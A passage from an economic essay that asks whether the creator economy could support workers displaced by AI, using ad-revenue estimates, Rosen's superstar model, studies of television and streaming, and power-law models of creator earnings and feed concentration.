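Revenue per hour is twice as high as in the illustrative case, but creators' share is only a third as large, so the average creator earns less. The second row is still a generous estimate of creators' income, because it counts everything advertisers spend on them, before platforms and agencies take their cuts.

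It also leaves out memberships, tips, merchandise and courses. The third row adds an assumed $37 billion for these, which is probably too much if brand deals really make up 70% of creators' income. Even with that addition, the pool could pay $50,000 to only about 1.5 million people, or 0.5% of Americans over 15.

In the fourth row, creators receive half of all the ad money that content brings in, including what now goes to television networks, newspapers and the platforms. That would be enough to give 2.2 million people $50,000 each. If 5% of Americans tried to make a living this way, they would still average less than $8,000 each.

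An error in the hours would not change any of the incomes. If the true figure is ten hours a day because people use two screens at once, revenue per hour falls from 62 to 22 cents, but creators still receive $132 per person. An error in the dollar figures would matter much more.

New entrants would lower the average income unless total revenue grew. Suppose 1% of Americans over 15, or 2.8 million people, share the $37 billion. If 1.5 million displaced workers joined them and the total stayed the same, the mean would fall from about $13,200 to $8,600. Keeping it at $13,200 would take another $20 billion a year, and the newcomers would still earn about a quarter of a living income.

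### What would enlarge the pool

IAB's *2026 Outlook Study* (2026) puts the growth in American spending on creators at 18%. At that rate, spending would rise from $37 billion to $112 billion in a little under seven years. The extra $75 billion would cover what 1.5 million newcomers need only if existing creators and platforms took none of it.

WPP's forecast is also optimistic. It expected creators' revenue worldwide to reach $377 billion by 2030, about double the 2025 figure. If the increase were split equally, it would provide another 3.8 million people with $50,000 each. The consulting firm that Cedar News cites expects only $178 billion by 2030, which is less than WPP's figure for 2025.

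One source of growth is money that now goes to television. WPP expects advertisers to spend more on social video than on TV in 2027, even without counting brand deals, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). TV ads, including those on streaming, brought in about $162.5 billion worldwide in 2025. If all of that money moved to creators' videos and platforms passed on 55%, it would support 1.8 million people at $50,000 each. The net gain would be smaller, because TV ads also pay journalists, actors and camera operators, many of whom would need new jobs if the money moved.

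Fans could also pay more, but PwC's *Global entertainment and media advertising revenues to hit US$1.4 trillion in 2030* (2026) describes "subscription fatigue" among streaming customers, which suggests that many households already think they have enough monthly bills. PwC expects strong growth in live music and trade shows, which would help touring musicians more than people who upload videos.

Growth in dollars also overstates how many more people creators' revenue can support, because typical pay rises too. WPP expects content-driven advertising to grow by 8.2% in 2026. If creators' revenue grew by 8% a year and typical pay by 5%, the revenue would double in nine years but would take more than 20 years to support twice as many people at typical pay.

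WPP expects time spent on social platforms to level off or fall, partly because people are starting to spend that time with AI chatbots and partly because governments are restricting children's access. It also expects growth in social media advertising to slow to single digits from 2027 and content's share of all advertising to fall by 2031, according to PPC Land's *WPP Media sees AI as advertising's $1.3 trillion growth engine in 2026* (2026).

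WPP expects ads in AI-generated search results to grow from $9.8 billion in 2026 to more than $120 billion in 2030. A lot of this money is coming out of traditional search budgets, so creators may not lose much ad revenue directly. But an AI answer can draw on a creator's video review of a vacuum cleaner and leave the reader no reason to watch the video.

Platforms also have more power over how the money gets divided. The five largest ad sellers, led by Google and Meta, raised their share of worldwide ad revenue from 36% in 2019 to 54% in 2024. A creator who dislikes their terms has few other places to find as large an audience.

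### If displaced workers spend less

Advertisers pay for attention because they want people to buy things. People who lose their salaries have more time to watch ads but less money to spend on the products advertised, so viewing hours could rise while advertising revenue falls.

If 100 employed people each spend 2.69 hours a day on media, the average for employed Americans, they spend 269 hours in total. If five of them lose their jobs and start spending 4.73 hours, the average for people who are not employed, the total rises to 279 hours. But if advertisers pay half as much for an hour of those five people's time, revenue falls slightly, to what 267 hours brought in before. Revenue falls whenever advertisers pay less than 57% as much for an hour of a displaced worker's time as for an hour of an employed person's.

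Many advertisers most want to reach high earners, who also have the least time. In 2025, full-time workers who earned more than $2,020 a week spent about 2.4 hours a day on TV, games, computers and reading, compared with about 2.8 hours for those who earned $840 or less.

The pandemic offers a rough test of whether ad revenue grows when people have more time at home but the economy is weak. In 2020, ad revenue outside China fell from $544 billion to $525 billion, although lockdowns kept many people at home with their screens. It rose 29% in 2021, when the economy recovered and governments were sending households money. Many other things changed in those two years, and online shopping surged, but ad revenue followed spending more closely than it followed free time.

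If AI makes the economy richer while displacing workers, total spending might not fall. The owners of AI companies and other capital could spend what workers no longer can, and advertisers would pay more to reach those owners. Some evidence suggests that advertising can grow this way. The share of US output that goes to workers has fallen to its lowest level since 1947, according to WPP Media's *2026 Global Midyear Forecast* (2026), while advertising's share of world GDP is the highest in more than 25 years.

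But part of that growth comes from AI companies buying ads for their own products, and those purchases could stop if investors lose interest in the companies. WPP's June forecast assumed no global recession. In its more pessimistic case, advertising would grow by 7.8% in 2026 instead of 8.9%, a difference of $13.3 billion.

Even if total ad spending holds up, it would move toward creators with wealthy viewers. A channel about sailing or watches might earn more than before, while one about cheap family meals might gain viewers as its ad rates fall. Creators who depend on payments from fans would be affected more directly, because a laid-off viewer can cancel a $5 membership the same day. Many displaced workers would start with an audience of friends and former colleagues, who are often in the same industry and may be losing their own jobs.

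## Why small differences in talent produce huge differences in pay

Earnings in attention markets are rarely equal. A few performers and authors earn enormous sums while others who are almost as good earn very little, which economists call the superstar effect. *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, gives the standard explanation. Rosen mentioned an estimate that the United States had about 200 full-time comedians. He suspected that vaudeville had employed more, although he saw no sign that Americans liked comedy any less.

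### When superstars appear

Rosen's explanation depends on two conditions in a market. The first is that lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent. Hearing several mediocre singers in a row, he wrote, "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". If a surgeon saves 10% more lives than other surgeons, most patients would pay more than 10% extra for the operation. Felix Koenig, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University who later tested the theory, says in the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023) that two mediocre comedians are much less rewarding than one good show.

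The other is that one performance can serve many people at almost no extra cost, like the recorded algebra lesson that does the work of thousands of tutors.

Even the best surgeon can replace only so many hips in a day. *Scaling peaks*, a book extract about the music business in Outlook Business, gives this as the reason the pay gap between top surgeons and lesser ones is much smaller than the gap between top musicians and other musicians. One stock photograph of a white coffee cup can serve any number of websites, but another photograph of a white coffee cup will do just as well, so nobody gets rich from stock photographs.

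### From quality to price

Suppose a comedy show has quality q, and a ticket costs p. Going also takes an evening and some trouble, which Rosen treated as a fixed amount, s, whether the show is good or bad. (Here p and s have different meanings than in the income equation for creators.) The full price of the show is p + s, and the full price per unit of quality is (p + s)/q.

Buyers look for the lowest full price per unit of quality. If one comedian offers a better deal than the others, people move to that comedian until the others cut their prices or lose their audiences. All the comedians who still have an audience must then offer the same deal, v:

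(p + s) / q = v

Solving for the ticket price gives

p(q) = vq − s

Suppose v is 20 cents and s is $10. A show of quality 100 can charge $10, a show of quality 90 can charge $8, and a show of quality 50 can charge nothing. The full price of the quality-50 show is $10, half that of the best show, but the buyer's time accounts for all of it. A show of quality 40 would have to pay people $2 each to come. If s were zero, the quality-50 show could charge half as much as the best one, and there would be much less reason for anyone to dominate.

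In this formula, two shows of quality 50 provide as much enjoyment as one show of quality 100. People still prefer the single show because it takes one evening instead of two. Rosen and Koenig both suggest that the two worse shows provide less enjoyment in total than the better one, which would make the preference even stronger.

For recorded work, the value of the audience's time, s, is usually larger than the ticket price, as Becker's way of counting time implies. Rushton, in *S is for superstars*, gives this as a reason why earnings are distributed so differently among violinists than among plumbers. A few violinists earn millions, and most earn very little from performing.

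### From price to income

A performer also decides how many people, m, to perform for. Reaching a larger audience takes more nights, a bigger hall or more promotion. Rosen also allowed for the experience getting worse as the crowd grows, since people at the back of a hall see less. Performers keep adding people until reaching one more costs as much as the ticket brings in. Better performers can charge more for a ticket, so they can profitably reach more people.

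Price and audience therefore both rise with quality, and income depends on price times audience. One more point of quality lets a performer charge each of m people v more, which adds v × m to income. Because m is larger for better performers, the same extra point adds more for them, so income rises faster and faster as quality rises.

### Three comedians, before and after recording

Ann, Ben and Cal are comedians whose shows have quality 100, 95 and 90. As before, v is 20 cents and s is $10. Suppose reaching m people costs 0.025m² dollars, so the 200th person costs $10 to reach. They perform in halls at first, then a recording technology makes every audience a thousand times cheaper to reach.

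Good shows are now plentiful, so people will not pay as much for quality. Suppose v settles at 10.7 cents, and people watch 17,300 shows instead of 540:

| | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 100 | 95 | 90 |
| **In halls:** price | $10.00 | $9.00 | $8.00 |
| Audience | 200 | 180 | 160 |
| Income after costs | $1,000 | $810 | $640 |
| **With recording:** price | $0.70 | $0.165 | none |
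| Audience | 14,000 | 3,300 | 0 |
| Income after costs | $4,900 | $272 | $0 |

Ann is about 5% better than Ben and earns 23% more in the halls. With recording, she earns 18 times as much as he does, although neither has become better or worse. Total spending on comedy rises from $4,900 to about $10,300, but Ben loses two thirds of his income. Cal would have to pay people 37 cents each to watch him.

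Ben reaches 18 times as many people as before, but each pays less than a fiftieth of the old price. Ann's price also falls a lot, but her audience is 70 times as large.

Whether Ben loses depends on how many more shows people want to watch. If v fell only to about 10.8 cents, people would watch 22,200 shows and he would break even. If they watched more, recording would make him richer. Cal would have no audience until they watched more than 33,300. Cheaper performances can therefore help performers in the middle of a market if demand grows enough. But each show takes up some of the attention budget, which grows slowly, so Ben's extra viewers would mostly have to give up something else.

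If reaching another person cost nothing, Ann could serve everyone. She could charge about 53 cents, because at that price Ben could not attract anyone even by performing for free. An audience of a million people would pay her about $526,000 for being slightly better than Ben, and he would get nothing.

### When everything is free

Ben keeps some of his audience because he charges 16.5 cents when Ann charges 70. He could not undercut her on YouTube, where her videos are free too. Viewers would spend the same hour watching either of them, and Ann's videos are better. He could run fewer ads than she does, but that would benefit viewers only slightly and reduce his own income. A market with free content may therefore be harder on people in the middle than the ticket market Rosen described.

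Variant's *The creator economy needs a middle class*, an essay from an investment firm, applies Rosen's argument to online creators, whose audiences are not limited by the size of a concert hall. It is less bleak than the example of Ann and Ben because it cites some creators who earn a middle-class income. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (2026) presents a model in which easy entry may intensify competition for attention and leave a few products with most of the demand, rather than spread the rewards more widely as some hope.

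### What television did to entertainers

Rosen's theory is hard to test because nobody has a reliable measure of talent to compare with income. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, avoided this problem by studying what happened when the technology changed and the performers stayed the same.

Early American television stations had to film most of their shows live and close to the antenna, so when a station opened in a city, local entertainers could suddenly reach far more people. In 1949 they could reach an average audience of 62,000, whereas theaters had held between 400 and 12,000. The government decided the order in which places got stations using fixed characteristics such as population, so the success of local entertainers did not determine when their city got one.

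Koenig used census records from 1940 to 1970 for actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labor markets. He compared how their pay changed in places that got a station with how it changed over the same years in places that did not. He measured pay by where each entertainer ranked among all American earners:

| Rank among all US earners | Effect of a local station on the number of entertainers there |
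|---|---|
| Top 1% | Doubled, from 4% of entertainers to 8% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | Up by about half, but too imprecise to rule out no change |
| 90th to 95th percentile | A smaller increase |
| 25th to 90th percentile | Fell throughout the range |
| Below the 25th percentile | Rose |

The total number of entertainers fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal, including places where no television was filmed. This estimate is less certain than the effect on top pay, since the data are consistent with a fall of about 1% to 22%.

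Television reduced the number of entertainers earning between the 25th and 90th percentiles. Those jobs matter most for absorbing displaced workers, because an office worker who turns to making a living as a creator is hoping for an income in that range.

Koenig also estimated that a station caused a 57% increase in the share of local entertainers' income that went to the top 1%. The share of the top 0.1% rose by even more, and the share of the top 10% by less. Rosen's theory implies this pattern of larger gains closer to the top. However, Koenig had to estimate the highest incomes because the census did not record them in full.

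Other changes in the 1940s and 1950s could have had similar effects, so Koenig checked for them in several ways. In 1948 the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting regulator, found an error in its model of how signals spread and stopped issuing licenses for four years. Top entertainers' pay did not rise in the places that were next in line for a station. In the places that did get stations, pay did not rise for doctors, engineers and managers, so a general rise in high incomes there does not explain the entertainers' gains.

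The invention of videotape in 1956 provided another test, because producers no longer had to film locally and filming moved to a few national centers. By 1970, local stars had lost their gains.

Korla Pandit was one of those stars. He was an organist who pretended to be Indian, wore a jeweled turban and had his own music show on a Los Angeles station. He won a local TV magazine's vote for the personality most deserving of national recognition, but he tried to become famous nationally and failed. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at mall openings.

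Television mostly widened the lead of performers who were already successful. Of the 1950 television stars whom Koenig could find in the 1940 census, about 60% were already in the top tenth of earners and fewer than 5% were in the bottom tenth.

Stars also needed employers to compete for them before their pay rose much. Top entertainers' pay hardly rose in places with only one station. Almost all of the increase came from places with several stations, where performers could take a better offer. Creators have few large platforms to choose from, so they may have less bargaining power than a popular comedian had in a city with three stations. But stars having less bargaining power would not make it easier for creators in the middle to earn money.

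The comparison with creators is imperfect because anyone can upload a video, whereas a television station had few hours to fill and chose who appeared. Television took audiences from weaker performers who never got on the air, but weaker creators can stay in the market and earn very little. The television study is therefore better evidence about what happens to middle incomes than about how many people would leave the market.

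Radio had a more mixed effect a generation earlier. In *Radio Killed the Dancehall Star*, Mauri compared American counties in the 1920s, using the effect of soil and terrain on radio signals to separate radio's influence from other differences between them. Overall, radio had no clear effect on the share of people who worked as musicians. But it reduced the share in counties where more than 80% of people lived in towns and cities, and raised it where 30% to 40% did.

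Mauri's explanation is that city people already had plenty of live music and used radio as a cheap replacement, while elsewhere radio gave people a taste for professional music, which they then paid to hear live. Ben's income also depends on how much demand grows. Most Americans now have more entertainment than they could ever watch, so a new wave of creators faces a market more like the city counties. Mauri counted musicians but did not measure their pay, so she could not tell whether the additional ones made a good living.

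### When a star leaves

In Rosen's model, performers are rivals. If Ann retires, good shows become scarcer, v rises, and Ben and Cal earn more. In 2019 Richard Blevins, who streams the video game Fortnite as Ninja, left Twitch, then the largest live-streaming site, for Microsoft's competing site, Mixer. His move gave researchers a chance to see whether rivals also gain when a performer leaves an online platform.

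*Star Wars* (Forderer, Gutt and Greenwood, 2025) compared other Fortnite streamers on Twitch with German ones for two months before and after Ninja left. The German streamers had shared few viewers with him because of the language and time difference. The remaining channels lost an average of 12.5% of their viewers, and streamers responded by producing about 20% less, with most cutting back rather than quitting. The same pattern followed the departures of two other stars, Shroud and Disguised Toast.

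A similar thing happened on China's leading live-streaming platform. Han (2023) found that after its top star was banned, other major influencers could not win back the lost demand, even by streaming for longer.

These results are evidence against the idea that stars simply take viewers from everyone else. Some people seem to visit a site for its star and then watch other streamers too. Someone optimistic that attention markets can employ displaced workers could reasonably argue that stars bring in audiences that newcomers can share.

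But the benefit is fragile for people in the middle. After Ninja left, the most popular third of streamers barely changed their output, while the middle third cut theirs by nearly 40%. The test is also imperfect, since Ninja was still streaming on another site and his fans could easily follow him there. A retirement would be closer to Rosen's case. The data cover viewers and output, so they do not show how much income the streamers lost.

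### Where the model falls short

**Tastes differ.** Rosen's formula ranks every performer on a single scale of quality, but some people would rather watch Cal than Ann. Suppose 1,000 people like his style enough to rate his shows 10% higher, at 99. He can then charge them 59 cents each and earn about $570, whereas without them he would have no audience. That is still less than the $640 he earned in the halls, where he did not need special fans. A market with many different tastes can support more performers, but each has fewer people to sell to.

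**Audiences get tired of seeing the same comedian.** Suppose a second show by the same person in one week is 12% less enjoyable. Ann's second show would be worth 88, so someone who watches three shows a week would see Ann, Ben and Cal once each. A comedian of quality 85 would still get no audience, because seeing Ann again is better. The desire for variety leads people to lower-ranked comedians only until they would rather see a favorite again. Someone might follow 50 creators to avoid getting bored, but if most people choose the same 50, other creators gain little.

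**Some performances have limited seats.** A comedian in a small club cannot serve a million people, so live work should spread income more widely than recordings do. But the top 1% of artists increased their share of concert revenue from 26% in 1982 to 60% in 2017, according to *The Economics of Rihanna's Superstardom*. Famous acts can earn more despite limited seats by raising prices, booking stadiums and adding cities to their tours. Limited seats protect other performers best when the audience wants something a touring star cannot provide, such as a band at a wedding.

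**Streaming may spread listening more widely.** Spotify states that the top 50 artists accounted for 13% of US streams in 2023, compared with nearly 25% of US sales at the height of the CD era. Spotify has an interest in presenting streaming as fair to artists, but the figure is plausible because a subscriber can try an unknown band at no extra cost. It does not contradict the concert figures, because the top 50 become a smaller fraction of all artists as the number of artists grows. If that number rises from 10,000 to a million, the top 50 go from being the top 0.5% to the top 0.005%. Their share could fall while that of the top 1% rises and the typical artist earns less.

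**Nobody knows quality in advance.** Buyers in the model know how good every show is, but real audiences have to find out, often by watching what other people watch. Luck and early popularity can therefore decide which of several equally good performers ends up in Ann's position.

**The model does not determine how many people can make a living.** Suppose $600 is a living income in the comedy example. Three comedians earn that much in the halls, but only one does after recording. If ten countries each had their own language and their own three comedians, recording would leave ten people with a living income instead of one, though pay within each country would be just as unequal. How many people a real market supports depends on how many separate audiences it has, how much they spend, and how cheaply one performer can reach all of them. Rosen's reasoning explains why a larger revenue pool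 need not give many more people a living income, but only data on actual earnings can show how many people earn one.

The number of people who stay in the market also depends on their other options. In Koenig's version of the model, entertainers leave when they could earn more in another job, and the 13% fall in employment is consistent with this. A comedian in 1950 who lost his audience could look for work in a growing economy. If AI makes office jobs harder to find, more people may keep making videos for very little money. The number of creators could then rise while the typical creator's income falls.

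## How popularity feeds on itself

Ann earned far more than Ben because she was slightly better. Large gaps can also open up between equally good performers if having an audience makes it easier to attract a bigger one. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. It hurts people who join a market late, because those already there have a lead that has nothing to do with skill.

### Why fans like what other fans like

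The economist Moshe Adler explained stardom this way in 1985, four years after Rosen's paper on superstars. He restates the argument in *Stardom and Talent* (Adler 2005), writing that with art, "the more you know, the more you enjoy". People learn about an artist by spending time with the work, discussing it with friends and reading about it. Friends are more likely to know a popular artist, and magazines are more likely to cover one, so a fan gets more enjoyment from choosing someone other people already like.

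Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are equally funny. The first hundred comedy fans pick at random, and by chance 40 pick Ann and 30 pick each of the others. The next fan is a little more likely to have a friend who knows Ann's jokes, so she picks Ann too. Some of Ben's fans switch for the same reason, and Ann's lead of ten grows until she is a star.

Artists also try to create an early lead. Adler mentions authors who buy copies of their own books to get onto the bestseller list, and musicians who pay disc jockeys to play their songs. The artists who do this best aren't necessarily the most talented.

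Rosen and Adler disagree about whether an equally good rival can take a star's audience. In Rosen's theory, the rival can do so by charging slightly less, so competition among equals would keep the star poor. In Adler's theory, the rival fails even at a lower price, because fans who switched would have nobody to talk to about their new favorite. A newcomer as good as the star could therefore have almost no audience while the star stays rich.

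Audiences may also conclude that the newcomer deserves to be less popular. Someone who has watched Ann for years and Ben for ten minutes will probably find Ben less funny, partly because they know more about Ann. Adler thinks people often mistake popularity for talent, which makes his theory hard to test by asking audiences who is better.

His argument suits some kinds of content better than others. Fans of a drama or a band enjoy talking about it, but someone looking for a video on fixing a leaking tap does not need friends who watch the same plumber. That person may still choose the video with the most views, assuming that other people had a reason to watch it.

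### Eight versions of the same music market

If early luck decides who becomes a star, running history again would produce different stars. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by building a small music market called Music Lab and running eight copies at once.

They put 48 songs by unknown bands on a website and recruited 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors who listened to a song had to rate it from one to five stars and could then download it for free. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and the researchers assigned people at random,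 so the worlds had no built-in differences.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world. In the first version, the songs appeared in random order with their download counts beside them. In the second, the most downloaded song was at the top of the list, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who could not see the counts, and the ranked list increased it further. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were hits. Each world had only about 17 downloads per song in the first experiment, so some disagreement was bound to happen by chance. To account for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the people who had not seen the counts into two random halves, each about the size of a world. The halves agreed with each other more than the worlds did.

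Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured it by how often people downloaded a song when they could not see the counts. They found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A skilled newcomer would have better odds than an unskilled one, but could still end up almost anywhere in the ranking.

The researchers suspect that social influence is much stronger outside the experiment, where songs get marketing and media coverage and listeners can talk to each other. But people may rely more on their own taste when they care about the choice, and the median visitor to Music Lab listened to one song and downloaded none.

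In a follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers showed visitors the songs' popularity rankings upside down. Most songs' false popularity became real over time, although the inversion did not last for the market as a whole. A creator who buys fake followers might therefore gain some real ones.

### A model without talent

A simple model shows how far popularity alone could go. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, use it to interpret creators' earnings. One new creator and one new follower arrive at each step, and the follower chooses whom to follow in one of two ways:

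- With probability g, the follower picks a creator at random, and every creator has the same chance.
- With probability 1 − g, the follower picks in proportion to existing audiences, so a creator with 200 followers is twice as likely to gain another as one with 100.

After t steps there are t creators with about t followers between them. A creator with x followers gains, on average,

dx/dt = g/t + (1 − g)x/t

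The random choices contribute g/t, and popularity contributes the rest. A creator who joined at step j started with no followers, so solving the equation gives

x = g/(1 − g) × [(t/j)^(1 − g) − 1]

These are the average results after a million creators have joined. The average creator has one follower in every row:

| Chance of a random pick (g) | Exponent (a) | Followers of the 100th creator to join | Followers of the 10,000th | Followers of the 500,000th |
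|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 | 13.6 | 5.3 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 99 | 9 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 442 | 6.9 | 0.10 |

In the bottom row, the 100th creator to join has more than 4,000 times as many followers as the 500,000th, even though no creator in this market is better than any other.

To find how many creators have at least x followers, we can rearrange the equation for x to see how early they must have joined. For large x, their share of all creators shrinks in proportion to x^(−1/(1 − g)). The share with close to x followers shrinks one power faster, as x^(−a), where

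a = 1 + 1/(1 − g)

This is a power law, and a is its density exponent. A lower g gives a lower a, which means a more unequal market.

New entrants do especially badly in the model. A creator with no followers can gain them only from the random picks, so when g is 0.1, a newcomer gains followers at a tenth of the average creator's rate. Of the million creators in the table, the last 100,000 to join hold about 0.5% of all followers when g is 0.9 and 0.05% when it is 0.1.

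For a recommendation system, g is roughly the share of attention that goes to creators regardless of how popular they already are. A platform can raise g by showing new uploads to a test audience and lower it by promoting whatever is already doing well. Engineers cannot just look g up, because it also depends on viewers, who share links and click on videos with high view counts.

Real viewers, unlike those in the model, have different tastes, lose interest in old favorites and sometimes notice talent, all of which could help a newcomer. The model's exponent a is at least 2, its value when g is zero, yet some of the exponents that Strauss and colleagues estimated from Patreon earnings are below 2. One possible reason is that income rises faster than audience size, as it did for Ann when she could charge more as well as reach more people.

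A power law is also weak evidence for this model, because differences in talent can produce one too. In the best-known version of the model, which Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert published in 1999, newcomers start with some connections, and a is always 3.

### How to read a tail exponent

Suppose m is the lowest income in a market. In a pure Pareto distribution, the simplest kind of power law, the share of people who earn at least x is

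(m/x)^z

The cumulative exponent, z, equals a − 1. Raising x tenfold divides the number of people who earn at least x by 10^z. If 10,000 creators earn at least $100 a month and z is 2, about 100 of them earn at least $1,000 and one earns at least $10,000. If z is 1, about 1,000 earn at least $1,000, 100 earn at least $10,000 and one earns at least $1 million.

We can also use z to work out what the typical creator earns:

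1. The mean is m × z/(z − 1), as long as z is above 1.
2. Half of all creators earn at least the median, so (m/median)^z = 1/2, and the median is m × 2^(1/z).
3. Dividing the median by the mean gives 2^(1/z) × (z − 1)/z.

To get into the top 1%, a creator has to earn at least m × 0.01^(−1/z). Creators above any cutoff earn z/(z − 1) times that cutoff on average, so the top 1% receive 0.01^(1 − 1/z) of all income.

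| Cumulative exponent (z) | Density exponent (a) | Share of income going to the top 1% | Median divided by mean | Median if the mean is $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5% | 0.84 | $42,000 |
| 2 | 3 | 10% | 0.71 | $35,400 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 22% | 0.53 | $26,500 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 46% | 0.30 | $14,800 |
| 1.1 | 2.1 | 66% | 0.17 | $8,500 |

When z is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect on the median. If the mean stays the same, lowering z from 1.2 to 1.1 cuts the median by more than 40%. With z at 1.1, the mean would have to be about $293,000 for the median to reach $50,000.

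If creators receive a mean of about $13,200 from US advertisers, as estimated earlier, the median under a pure Pareto distribution would be about $9,300 when z is 2 and only about $2,300 when z is 1.1.

When z is 1 or lower, the formulas stop working because the average income becomes infinite. A real market always has a finite average, but a few huge incomes can account for most of it, so the average can change sharply when one star joins or leaves.

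These numbers are easy to misread because some authors report a and others report z, often calling both "the exponent". Strauss and colleagues report a. Someone who mistakes a density exponent of 2.1 for a cumulative one will calculate that the top 1% receive 9% of income instead of the correct 66%. Readers can tell the two apart by checking whether the formula describes people who earn about x or people who earn at least x.

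Real incomes usually follow a power law only in the tail, above some minimum. The tail covered about 5% to 55% of creators on the sites Strauss and colleagues studied. If it covers less than half, the median creator is outside it, and the formula for the median does not apply. Suppose the tail is the top 10% of creators and z is 1.1. The top 1% of all creators are then the top tenth of the tail, and they receive 0.1^(1 − 1/1.1), or 81%, of the tail's income. The exponent gives no information about what the other 90% of creators earn.

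The biggest star's income is an even worse guide. Strauss and colleagues point out that a larger market usually has a richer top earner even if it is no more unequal, just as selling more lottery tickets makes a very lucky winner more likely. When z is 1.1 and total revenue grows in proportion to the number of creators, a market with ten times as many creators has a top earner who makes about eight times as much. Displaced workers could join a growing market in large numbers, and its stars would get richer while the typical creator's income stayed the same.

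### Whether feeds spread attention or concentrate it

Recommendation systems now decide much of what people watch, and they can strengthen or weaken cumulative advantage. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of 1,000 users for 30 days to compare different ways of ranking posts. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every creator gets the same exposure and close to 1 when a single creator gets all of it.

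| How the feed ranks posts | Gini coefficient for creators | Creators whose posts appeared in anyone's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Newest first | 0.32 | Nearly all |
| Most popular first | 0.85 | 29% |
| Posts that similar users liked | 0.26 | All |
| Followed accounts, newest first | 0.37 | Nearly all |
| Followed accounts, most popular first | 0.73 | Nearly all |

The simulated users chose posts at random from their feeds, so no post was better than any other. When the feed put the most popular posts first, a post's popularity in its first two hours still had a correlation of 0.98 with its later exposure. Recommending posts that similar users liked removed this link almost entirely. But real versions of that method tend to favor popular items, because real users' tastes overlap.

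*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used feeds that other researchers had collected from American Twitter users in February 2023. For 376 people, it compared the algorithm's feed with the chronological feed the same person would have seen. The algorithm's feeds showed about 11,800 different accounts, compared with 22,900 in the chronological ones. Exposure was also more centralized in the algorithm's feeds, with a score of 0.46 against 0.24.

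Much of that increase came from Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company and appeared in 179 people's algorithmic feeds and 94 people's chronological ones. Twitter was an unusual case that month, but Musk's account does not explain why the number of accounts fell by almost half.

Netflix ran the largest recent test, and its results are more encouraging. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Netflix during the research, studied 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept an older version of the recommendation system, while the rest received each improvement as engineers released it. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles and toward the next 45%. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2%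 for plays. People also watched 0.37% more, so the system was not simply recommending titles that nobody wanted.

Aridor and colleagues think this happened because a recommendation system falls back on popular titles when it has too little data about the others. A better system needs less data to work out who would enjoy a moderately popular show. But the least popular half of titles gained almost nothing, because so few people had watched them that even the better system had little data to work with. New creators start with no viewing data, so they are more like that bottom half. Netflix also selected even its least popular titles, whereas a new creator's first YouTube video has not been through a similar selection.

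TikTok gives unknown creators a better chance of being seen. According to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026), most views come from its For You feed, which shows people posts by accounts they do not follow, so a post's reach depends only loosely on its creator's follower count.

Most posts still reach very few people. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) collected nearly every post still available from one hour in April 2024, more than five million of them, and estimated that people posted 269 million times that day. The collected posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common view count was about 100.

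A loose link between followers and views also makes a creator's income less predictable. Penn State describes research, now several years old, which found that a political TikTok account's most popular video had 64 times as many views as its typical one, compared with 40 times on YouTube. At those ratios, if a creator posts 50 videos and 49 get typical views, the other one accounts for 57% of the creator's views on TikTok and 45% on YouTube. The creator could then go most of a year without another hit.

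Platforms may also have a financial reason to leave weaker creators without any audience. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) models a platform that maximises ad revenue and uses attention to reward creators for making better content. In this model, the most profitable feed shows the most able creators' videos to everyone, including people with little interest in the subject. It shows videos by creators of medium ability only to viewers who like that kind of content, and it filters out the least able creators.

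A 2026 version of *Algorithmic Attention* describes an "attention cliff", where a creator receives either a sizable audience or none. A very small audience would not motivate the creator to improve enough to justify taking viewers' time away from ads. This is a theory about what would be profitable for a platform, and it does not show that any platform works this way. If one did, its feed would give a newcomer just below the cliff no audience, so the newcomer could not get by on a small one.

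## What creators are measured to earn

Most platforms keep creators' earnings private, so the evidence comes from data researchers bought from Patreon, files leaked from Twitch, totals companies choose to publish, and surveys. Each source covers a different group of people, so two accurate figures for "the typical creator" can differ widely. As before, a living income means $50,000 a year, or about $4,170 a month.

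### Patreon

Strauss and colleagues bought monthly earnings data from Patreon for March of 2018, 2021 and 2024. Patreon does little to help fans discover creators, so most members first find a creator on another site. To compare those sites, they kept only creators who earned more than $10 a month and linked to at most one social platform. They report a sample of 104,719 creators, but the counts in their tables add up to about 201,000, perhaps because one creator can appear in more than one year.

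| Where the creator's audience is | Median per month | Mean per month | Top quarter starts at | Density exponent, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | $47 | $250 | $119 | 1.80 |
| Instagram | $59 | $226 | $142 | 1.84 |
| Twitch | $46 | $198 | $105 | 1.93 |
| Facebook | $47 | $149 | $99 | 1.94 |
| Patreon only | $57 | $278 | $154 | 2.24 |
| Twitter | $72 | $373 | $215 | 2.35 |

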